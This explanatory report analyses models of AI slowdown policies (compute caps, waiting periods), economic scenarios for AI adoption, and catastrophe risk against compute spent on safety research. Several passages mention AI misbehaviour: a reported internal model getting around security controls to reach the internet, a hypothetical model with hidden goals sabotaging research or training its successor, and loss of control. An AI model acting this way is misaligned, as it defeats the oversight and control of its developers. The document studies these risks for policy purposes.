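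The cap also delays progress at a different stage. Suppose a cap makes the invented laboratory work at two-thirds of its normal speed throughout. The months needed for each model are then:

| Model | No policy | Two-month wait | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15.75 |

The cap causes the longer delay overall, but more than half of that delay comes before B. By the time the laboratory is working on D, the wait slows it more than the cap does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports the same pattern from simulations. A rule that limits companies to older models, perhaps nine months old, for AI research allows faster progress than a cap while AI is less capable, but slower progress later.

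The group would prefer to gain time late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can do more to help with safety research and government. By that standard, a month gained before D is worth more than a month gained before B, so the policy with the larger total delay could be worse. But the group also sees a case for gaining time early if competitors can easily steal a company's models or copy their abilities, because slowing down early would leave the company with less worth stealing.

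elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say that this could well change. Politics aside, they would combine the two, with the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term benefits. The difference between the one-year and two-month figures therefore doesn't settle which kind of policy is better. It compares a very strict cap with a fairly short wait, and for different milestones.

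### How much depends on the assumptions

Lifland describes his assumptions about the waiting period as generous. In the simulation, the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under Amodei's version, the invented laboratory would never have to wait if it reached B through ten small upgrades, none large enough to count. Much of the delay therefore depends on how a regulator defines a new model.

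Size limits create a similar loophole. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would combine a compute cap with a waiting period, but only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors on it, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They point out that AI methods are probably improving so quickly that a new model below the limit could beat the older, larger models that the waiting period lets researchers use. Researchers would then switch to the smaller model. They think the bill might delay AI by a year or so, but call this quite optimistic. Lucas warned about this kind of response, and a simulation includes it only if the analyst builds it in.

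The starting date matters just as much. The California bill would take effect in April 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates research is May. The delay is zero in every run where AI reaches this milestone before the law takes effect. If that happens in more than half the runs, the median delay is zero, even if the law delays the milestone by a year in all the others.

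The estimated delay also depends on which companies are assumed to wait. Suppose the leading laboratory would reach a milestone in month 12 and its rival two weeks later. If a rule delays the leader by two months but doesn't delay the rival, the rival reaches the milestone first, only two weeks later than the leader would have without the rule. The leader is still delayed by two months, which is what its investors care about. The rival might also take longer than this example assumes. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown of American companies to slow Chinese ones as well, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

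The no-slowdown baseline is becoming less realistic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Anthropic also has its 14-day wait. If every company already waited 14 days, a law requiring 60 days would delay superintelligence by another 89 days rather than 126, assuming that both of Gould and Bostock's figures come from the same simulated run.

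The largest uncertainty is how quickly AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's model assumes rapid improvement in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. ronbodkin argues that one part of this judgement, telling whether a better test result means a better model in practice, will improve much more slowly because researchers can't easily check it. In his version of the model, AI becomes able to automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 under the fast assumption and in February 2029 under the slow one. This single assumption moves the baseline by 20 months, several times more than any of the waiting periods do.

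A 20-month error in the baseline need not produce a similar error in the delay, because both matched runs would contain it. But the delay does depend on how fast AI improves research. If each new model made the invented laboratory only 20 percent faster than the last, a two-month wait would delay it by about ten days per model instead of a month. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can support a waiting period as a precaution that would cause little delay if they are right.

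None of these figures is precise. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. Larsen and Dean, who published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, describe the one-year delay as a rough estimate and are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Most of the estimates come from one group, and Gould and Bostock used that group's model, so their agreement shows that the calculations are consistent, but not that the model is right. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers, because only a very different model would make the six-week pretraining delay matter more than a strict cap.

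### Reasons to wait besides delay

A waiting period can be worth having even if it barely delays AI. During the wait, people can test the new model before it can influence its successor. A model with hidden goals could sabotage the research or train the next model to share those goals, and the AI Futures Project counts postponing that danger as a separate advantage of the policy. Lifland also sees a short wait as useful practice, because a company that has tried waiting 14 days will know more about how to run a longer wait, including how to stop its staff from using the model by accident.

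The pretraining delay hardly moves the milestones, but it has already produced results of this kind. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of that work would have happened anyway, so the 18,000 figure overstates what the delay achieved. Even so, the 2 to 3 days in the table are a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile.

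Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and proposes that a company not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. Many more people would discover the model's faults, and voters and governments would see what AI can do while there was still time to react. The leading company would also find it harder to gain power by keeping its best AI to itself.

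One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to use for building the next one. If a company can't reliably stop its AI from helping a stranger make a biological weapon, it can hardly trust the same AI to work unsupervised on a more powerful successor. This reply is persuasive for models whose behaviour the company can't control, but weaker for misuse. A company can choose its own researchers and watch them closely, which it can't do with millions of customers, so a model could be safe to use internally and still be too dangerous to release.

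Patel's rule could also cause a delay much longer than 90 days. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Under Patel's rule, it could not use any of them for capabilities research until 90 days after the pause ended. An analyst could not simulate the delay as a fixed wait, because it would depend on how quickly Anthropic made its models safe enough to release.

More time alone does not guarantee any of these benefits. The delay in the table would be the same whether a company spent the 14 days testing the model or did nothing with them. More time can even add to the danger. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower research gives safety work longer to catch up but also leaves people exposed for longer at each level of capability.

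## Adoption and economic output compared with a world without AI

The slowdown simulations compare two futures that both contain advanced AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, instead compares three scenarios for the United States with a future without AI. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6 percent higher by the start of 2030 than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one.

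### The economy without AI

In the baseline, GDP grows by 2 percent a year. About a third of a percentage point comes from growth in the labour force and the rest from higher output per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not due to the amounts of labour and capital used, grows by 1 percent a year, as it has since the Second World War. Wages rise by 1.67 percent a year, in step with output per worker. Workers as a group always receive 60 percent of national income, and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent.

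The baseline labour market is based mostly on data from before AI spread. Korinek and colleagues used surveys from 2010 to 2019 for the rates at which Americans lose jobs, find new ones and change occupation. But they took the unemployment rate and the size of each occupation from 2025, when many firms were already using AI, so they assume that AI had not yet changed either.

### From tasks to GDP

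The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. An instance is one performance of a task. AI's contribution depends on three inputs. The first is the share of tasks that AI can affect, weighted by what employers pay for them. The second is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. The third is the productivity gain per instance, on a logarithmic scale where 0.30 means that AI makes the work 35 percent more productive, 0.45 means 57 percent more productive, and 0.80 means more than twice as productive.

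| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of those instances done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per instance | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| TFP above the baseline | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the baseline | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the baseline | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

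Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work in the economy for which people use AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These employ 62 percent of workers, so the 30 percent in the extreme scenario is about half of cognitive workers' work.

Multiplying all three inputs gives the average gain across the work that people did before AI. That work accounts for only 60 percent of costs, so TFP rises by about 0.6 times the average gain. GDP still rises by more than the average gain.

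GDP rises by more than TFP because the economy also gains capital. When AI takes over an instance completely, the work moves from a person to a newly built data centre, and the person can do something else. Apart from those still looking for work, the economy then has as many workers as before and more capital. In the substantial scenario, the gain in TFP adds 3.1 points to GDP, the extra capital adds about 5.5 (a 13.8 percent increase times capital's 40 percent share of income), and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The total is roughly 8.1 percent, close to the model's 8.3 percent.

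GDP depends partly on how often AI replaces people instead of helping them. AI does the work alone in 50 percent of the cases where it is used in the modest scenario, 75 percent in the substantial one and 90 percent in the extreme one. For people, one new task appears for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario and one for every four in the substantial scenario, while none appear in the extreme one.

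The weakest assumption in the calculation is how quickly investors add capital when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly fast response because investors worldwide finance computing power and builders can install it in a year or two. They acknowledge that this response is faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. In the extreme scenario, a much slower response cuts the GDP gain from 32 to 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of capital raises it to 43 percent. The average wage varies even more, from 9 percent below the baseline with slow investment to 30 percent above it with unlimited capital.

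Some of the extra GDP also goes to replacing worn-out capital. In the model, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times annual GDP. The extreme scenario has 56 percent more capital, so replacement uses about 10 of the 32 extra points of GDP.

Faster scientific discovery adds almost nothing to economic output by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent above the baseline by then, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and the model doesn't let research improve AI. The model can therefore reflect AI improving itself only through the three inputs.

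### Pay and jobs

The effects on workers depend heavily on their occupation:

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, compared with the baseline | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
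| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive workers lose tasks to AI, and some of them have to find work elsewhere. Other workers gain because demand for work only they can do rises as the economy gets richer. If AI speeds up the design and permitting of buildings, for example, construction firms will need more builders. Programmers can't become builders quickly, so builders' pay rises while programmers look for work.

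The speed at which wages adjust determines how much of the loss to cognitive workers comes from lower pay and how much from unemployment, and economists have no agreed figure for that speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below the baseline but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, pay is 2.8 percent above the baseline but 24 percent are unemployed. Cognitive workers lose a great deal of income in both cases, so the total loss is a more reliable finding than the 11.5 percent fall in pay.

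The division into two groups is crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model to the public, mentions nursing as a less exposed job that displaced programmers could move into. But the paper counts health practitioners, including registered nurses, as cognitive workers, so a programmer who retrains as a nurse stays in the model's shrinking group.

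### Below the baseline, but above today

Wages grow in the baseline, so a wage can fall below the baseline and still be higher than today's. Without AI, pay would rise by about 6 percent after inflation between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, so someone earning $100 a day in mid-2026 would earn about $106. If AI left their pay 3 percent below the baseline, they would earn about $103.

| Pay in cognitive occupations, 2030 | Compared with no AI | Compared with mid-2026 |
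|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | about +6% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | about +6% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | about −6% |

Anthropic's own page confuses the two comparisons when it says that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in the substantial scenario and "fall by more than 10% by 2030" in the extreme one. Both statements are true only relative to the baseline. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) repeated the first claim in Fortune, saying that wages "stall". A programmer who reads this will expect no raise for years, although in the model's substantial scenario programmers get almost the same raise as they would without AI.

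Workers' total income can hold steady even as their share of income falls. In the extreme scenario, their share is a quarter lower and GDP is a third higher than without AI, so their total income is almost unchanged (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60 of GDP without AI). Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain in GDP. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their income, and other workers gain nearly the same amount.

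Korinek and colleagues estimate that fully compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare together. They call transfers on this scale in response to new technology unprecedented. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic because, over ten years, much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. Governments can also tax consumption instead of work, and they have found money quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain once paid about 5 percent of GDP to compensate slaveowners after abolition.

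The argument about retirement is good, though Tabarrok concedes that it matters little by 2030. The precedents are weaker, because both payments were smaller than 9 percent and neither was permanent. Tabarrok also ran the model for ten years, whereas Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030, largely because they left out robots that could do physical work. Over a longer period, robots might also take the jobs that displaced workers are supposed to move into.

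Workers can do worse with moderately capable AI than with highly capable AI. In Tabarrok's ten-year run, the modest scenario is the only one in which workers as a whole would need compensation. Korinek and colleagues describe a similar case. People use AI as much as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks, and the supply of capital is slow. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the baseline, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

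### What counts as adoption

The second input, the share of instances done with AI, is an adoption rate, but surveys usually report a different kind. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and in late 2025, 18 percent did. Weighted by number of workers, the figure was 32 percent. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks. The payments company Ramp measures the share of businesses whose card and invoice spending shows that they pay for AI, which was 56.1 percent in August 2026, according to Nolan.

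Korinek and colleagues put AI adoption in mid-2026 at only 10 percent. In a survey of firms, a law firm that uses AI for one contract in twenty counts as a full adopter, even though it does the other nineteen without it. The 10 percent covers only the tasks that AI can affect, which they put at 14 percent of the economy, so by their estimate AI handles about 1.4 percent of all work.

Putting a share of firms into the model in place of a share of instances exaggerates what AI has already done:

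| Figure used as the share of instances | Value | Implied gain in TFP so far |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues' estimate | 10% | 0.3% |
| Firms that use AI | 18% | 0.5% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 32% | 0.9% |
| Businesses that pay for AI, from Ramp | 56% | 1.6% |

The calculation uses the substantial scenario's starting gain of 0.35 per instance. Someone who used Ramp's figure would also conclude that America had almost reached the extreme scenario's 60 percent adoption in the summer of 2026. Comparing the Census figure for late 2025 with Ramp's for August would show adoption tripling in less than a year, though most of the difference could come from counting different things.

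The share of firms using AI can also stay flat while their use grows. Ramp's figure rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, which Nolan takes as a sign that adoption is slow. But Ramp's economist told Nolan that companies were using more tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for their models' work. Spending is also a poor measure of use, because the price per token fell by 41 percent between March and September, so a company could have used 50 percent more tokens and still paid less.

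Korinek and colleagues arrived at the 10 percent by judgement, scaling down the survey figures. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, so it measures which tasks people already do with AI. The values for 2030 come from experts' ratings of what AI could do, so some of the growth between the two dates comes from the change of measure. The gain per instance is also uncertain. Trials in firms suggest 0.30 to 0.45, but an estimate from conversations with Claude gives 1.6, which would make people five times as productive.

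### What the public expects

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model.

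The median result is a GDP 8.6 percent above the baseline, close to the substantial scenario. But nobody asked the respondents about GDP, so this is not what the public expects in the ordinary sense. The figure also comes from only 3,259 people, because half of the sample answered about 2027 instead of 2030 and many others were unsure about at least one question.

Anthropic's web page gives the typical respondent's figure as 10 percent, but calculating the figure for each respondent separately and then taking the median gives 8.6 percent. The difference may come from the order of the calculation, which also affected the median delays. Putting the median answer to each question into the model's approximate formula gives 10 or 11 percent.

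The wording of the questions matters even more. The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues translate into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when Morning Consult asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks that take up only 27 percent of their hours. Using that answer would lower the first input from 0.44 to about 0.17, below its value in the modest scenario.

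### One formula, two answers

Disagreements about inputs had already divided economists in 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1 percent in ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

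| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| GDP share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product: gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences all push the result in the same direction, so together they produce a tenfold gap. Exposure contributes the most. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of individual tasks, and the 60 percent from a study of the abilities each job requires. An ability such as reading comprehension is part of many tasks that AI cannot finish by itself, so the higher figure may well be too high. Even in the extreme scenario, AI affects only half of all tasks by 2030.

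On the second input, Aghion and Bunel have the better argument. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, so using it for the next ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper over that period. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the same study implies about 50 percent.

To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, and treated the average productivity gain of 40 percent as a 40 percent cut in cost. But someone who gets 40 percent more done needs only 29 percent less time for each task. Correcting this would lower Aghion and Bunel's result to about 5 percent, still more than seven times Acemoglu's.

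Korinek and colleagues' first-order formula for TFP has nearly the same form. In their extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 percent of all work, the same share that Aghion and Bunel assume (0.6 × 0.5). But TFP rises by 13.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent in Aghion and Bunel, mainly because the gain per instance is about twice as large. The rise also takes six years instead of ten. In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7 percent, which matches Acemoglu's total but also takes only six years. These TFP figures are comparable with each other but not with the GDP gains, which include the additional capital.

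### How solid the baseline is

Nobody can check the baseline directly because the American economy already uses AI. The scenarios charted in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) differ in January 2026, when annual GDP ranges from $30.98 trillion without AI to $31.17 trillion in the scenario with the highest output. Depending on the scenario, AI had therefore added up to about $190 billion, or 0.6 percent, before the period the model was built to explore.

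An error in the baseline's growth rate would hardly affect the percentage gains, because the model calculates how far AI moves the economy away from the baseline. The error would affect the comparison with today, however, and uncertainty about baseline growth makes it hard to tell which scenario is coming true. In the modest scenario, the economy grows by 2.4 percent in its last year, compared with 2 percent in the baseline, but official forecasts for American growth range from 1.8 to 3 percent. If growth turned out to be 2.4 percent, AI could have added 0.4 points, more than that, or nothing.

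Investment in AI makes the data harder still to interpret. Building data centres raises GDP long before anyone uses them productively, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies now spend each year could easily hide a productivity effect of a few tenths of a percent. A no-AI baseline based on the last two years of growth would therefore count part of the AI boom as normal growth. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by starting in 2024 and using the long-run average. But the model omits the boom's effect on demand, and according to Anthropic, several economists who reviewed a draft asked them to say so more clearly.

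The 60 percent share for workers is also questionable. It is a conventional figure for the United States, but Brown reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Because the formula multiplies by this share, starting from 53 percent would make the first-order gain in TFP about an eighth smaller in every scenario.

The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. Ordinary recessions mostly cancel out of the comparison, but recessions caused by AI do not. If investors lost faith in AI and the resulting crash cut GDP by 3 percent, it would wipe out the entire gain of the modest scenario. Job losses can also lead to more job losses, because people without work spend less and the businesses they used to buy from then lay off staff. As Nolan points out, the model calculates GDP only from what the economy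 can produce and does not account for whether anyone can afford to buy it. The 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario is therefore probably too low, at least if governments do nothing.

Other economists doubt that the extreme scenario could happen. Nolan reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll, who also commented on a draft of the paper, thinks such growth would require five things, including much faster adoption than that of any earlier technology and no major AI-related cyber incidents. Some reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

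### What the model is for

Korinek and colleagues built the model mainly because published estimates of AI's effects differ enormously and use different methods, so readers can't tell what the disagreement is about. With one model and one baseline, two economists can trace their disagreement to a particular input and then measure that input. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because the scenarios are not predictions. They hope that data on capabilities, adoption and productivity will show within a year or two which scenario the country is heading for, although nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

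This makes the model good at comparing beliefs about AI, but the three scenarios differ in what AI can do as well as in how much people use it, so they are not deployment pathways. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Brown that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". An analyst can use the model to show the effect of a choice by changing only adoption.

If AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but government rules limit its use to 40 percent of the instances where it could help, instead of 60 percent, the product of the three inputs would fall from 0.24 to 0.16. By the model's approximate formula, the country would lose about a third of the GDP gain, or roughly ten percentage points, and the shift away from cognitive jobs would shrink by a similar share.

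## Catastrophe risk and the cost of reducing it

A model that leaves out catastrophes can show how much a limit on AI would reduce output, but not how much it would improve safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model to compare the two. It follows one AI company through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

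In the baseline scenario, called full speed, the company devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It reaches the endpoint after 18 months. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI before then is 75 percent.

The 75 percent figure, like the 18 months, comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project and was not estimated from data. The AI Futures Project gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. In the same example, strict regulation lowers the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derived a figure for the productivity of safety research by interpreting the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. This interpretation makes safety research quite powerful, since at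 full speed its findings halve the remaining danger about every eight months.

The 5 percent figure for safety has slightly more evidence to support it. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. That figure covers only research, so safety's share of all the company's computing power would be smaller.

### Risk per month and risk per step

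Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which determines the probability of catastrophe, P:

P = 1 − e^(−H), or the other way round, H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The probability is lower than the cumulative hazard because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. For example, a hazard of 0.1 a month for 12 months adds up to 1.2, which gives a probability of 70 percent.

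In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment has two sources, and safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because at any time people could misuse it or it could act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, which is dangerous however long it takes. Gan assumes that each source accounts for half of the hazard at full speed, and that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the rise in capability.

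Slowing down spreads the same increase in capability over more months. This adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so without safety research a slower company would be in more danger. But the extra months give safety knowledge time to grow before the company reaches the most dangerous capability levels.

Delaying a training run can lower or raise the chance of catastrophe, because safety research reduces the hazard of the run but the current model remains hazardous during the wait. Suppose a company is about to start a run with a hazard of 0.40, its current model has a hazard of 0.02 a month, and safety research halves both every eight months. If the company starts at once, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. If it waits eight months, the hazard of the run falls to 0.20 and the wait adds about 0.12, so the chance is 27 percent. But if the current model's hazard started at 0.05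 a month, the wait would add 0.29 and raise the chance from 33 to 39 percent, even with the same progress in safety research.

### What a slower pace costs

More computing power speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes an elasticity of one half, so the pace is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for capability research. If the company halves the research share, the pace at a given date and level of capability falls to √0.5 ≈ 0.71 of what it was.

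At 0.71 of the pace, 18 months of progress would take 25.5 months if the company bought no more chips. In the model, however, its computing power doubles every six months, so it does the postponed work with more chips. It finishes in month 22.1, only about four months late.

Gan measures the cost of a policy by the services customers lose. The value of these services depends on how good the AI is and, again, on the square root of the computing power customers get, so the first units taken away reduce it the least. Cutting customers' share of computing power from 45 to 35.2 percent, a 22 percent reduction, lowers the value of their services by only 11.5 percent. Slower research also reduces that value because better models reach customers later. Lost services can therefore measure the cost of improving safety either by giving customers less computing power or by slowing research.

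The main results allow a loss of 11.5 percent of the services that customers would receive at full speed during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The same loss is 0.37 percent of five years of services. Both percentages are correct, so people arguing for or against the policy can choose the one that suits their case. The loss is measured in services rather than money because the model contains no prices.

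### What the budget buys

If customers give up a constant share throughout, the budget raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of the computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Spending the same budget earlier reduces the risk further. With a safety share of 25.8 percent for the first 30 percent of the climb and 5 percent after that, the risk falls to 52.1 percent. The best schedule Gan found has twelve stages. It starts with more than a third of the computing power going to safety research, returns to 5 percent by the halfway point, and leaves a risk of 51 percent.

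In all three schedules, capability research keeps its 50 percent share and every milestone arrives on its original date. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore comes from taking computing power away from customers rather than from a slowdown.

Early safety research protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, and it takes less service away from customers because the company's computing power is still small and its models are weaker. In older economic models, by contrast, societies tend to spend more on safety as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions: a loss of service counts equally whenever it occurs, the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. The third assumption is debatable, and if safety researchers learned more simply because their 5 percent of computing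 power came to include more chips, there would be less reason to do the research early.

### From 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14

Readers who find 75 percent far too high can start from another number. Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, and the twelve-stage schedule then lowers it to 13.8 percent. Converting the probabilities into cumulative hazard shows what the two cases have in common:

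- from 75 to 51 percent: H falls from 1.386 to 0.714, a cut of 48.5 percent
- from 25 to 13.8 percent: H falls from 0.288 to 0.148, also a cut of 48.5 percent

The cut in percentage points is very different, at 24 in one case and 11 in the other. The same schedule gives these results for four assumed levels of risk:

| Risk at full speed | Risk with the schedule | Cut in percentage points | Share of the probability removed | Share of the hazard removed |
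|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 | 23% | 48.5% |
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 | 32% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 | 45% | 48.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 48% | 48.5% |

The relative cut in probability isn't stable either. At low risks it is almost the same as the cut in hazard, but at high risks it is much smaller, because many of the catastrophes that the policy prevents at one moment would happen later anyway. Only the share of hazard removed stays the same. With it, readers can put in their own estimate of the full-speed risk, P:

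risk with the schedule = 1 − (1 − P)^0.515

Someone who believes in a 40 percent risk gets 23 percent.

This works because changing the assumed risk multiplies the hazard at every moment by the same factor, both on the baseline and under the policy. Errors in other parts of the baseline don't cancel as fully. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The funding threshold in its last column, explained below, shows who should give up computing power for safety.

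| Changed assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with best customer-funded schedule | Share of hazard removed | Funding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 51.0% | 48.5% | 63.5% |
| Full-speed risk is lower | 25% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 63.5% |
| A 12-month pause would leave a risk of 30%, not 40% | 75% | 43.2% | 59% | 64.5% |
| The pause would leave a risk of 50% | 75% | 58.1% | 37% | 62.0% |
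| Takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 75% | 25.4% | 79% | 60.9% |

If takeoff lasts twice as long as Gan assumes, the policy removes more than three quarters of the hazard instead of half, because the extra safety research has twice as long to produce results. Anyone who quotes the 48.5 percent figure therefore relies on a forecast of how long takeoff will last and a guess about how productive safety research is, even if they don't claim to know the level of risk. The funding threshold barely changes in any of these cases.

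The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period matters even more. Gan also tests a case in which the hazard from the most capable AI continues afterwards and fades only as safety knowledge grows. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with a constant schedule on the same budget. The constant schedule still removes roughly 40 percent of the cumulative hazard, but the probabilities barely show this because both are close to 100 percent.

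The same arithmetic applies to limits on monthly risk. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing each company a risk of up to about 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk for 18 months have a combined risk of 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the project's example. If the limit slows them down and takeoff lasts 30 months, the combined risk is 60 percent. A monthly limit therefore caps the total only if the number of months is also limited. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator who wants to promise both a monthly ceiling and a deadline has to know how unproductive safety research could turn out to be, because the company must learn enough to meet the ceiling before the deadline.

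### Who should give up the computing power

Taking computing power for safety from capability research removes more hazard than taking it from customers, because it also slows capability growth and gives safety knowledge more time to develop. When safety receives 14.8 percent of computing power, Gan finds that shifting another percentage point from research removes 25 percent more hazard than shifting one from customers. The shift from research also delays the endpoint by 0.11 months, or about three days.

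Customers can lose a lot from those three days. At the endpoint, the company no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its computing power. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones that increase. Taking computing power from customers then does less harm than taking it from capability research. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, or if nobody wants the extra services, customers stay at 45 percent and lose little by waiting. In that case, capability research should give up some computing power too.

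Whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on the share customers will get after the endpoint. The funding threshold is the customer share at which the loss is the same for either source, and it is 63.5 percent in Gan's main case. If customers will get more than that, the computing power should come from them, and if they will get less, capability research should contribute. Since safety research keeps 5 percent, customers can get at most 95 percent, so a threshold above 95 percent means that capability research should contribute whatever happens at the endpoint.

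| Changed assumption | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Elasticity of research pace is 0.3, not 0.5 | 98.2% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, not 50% | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |

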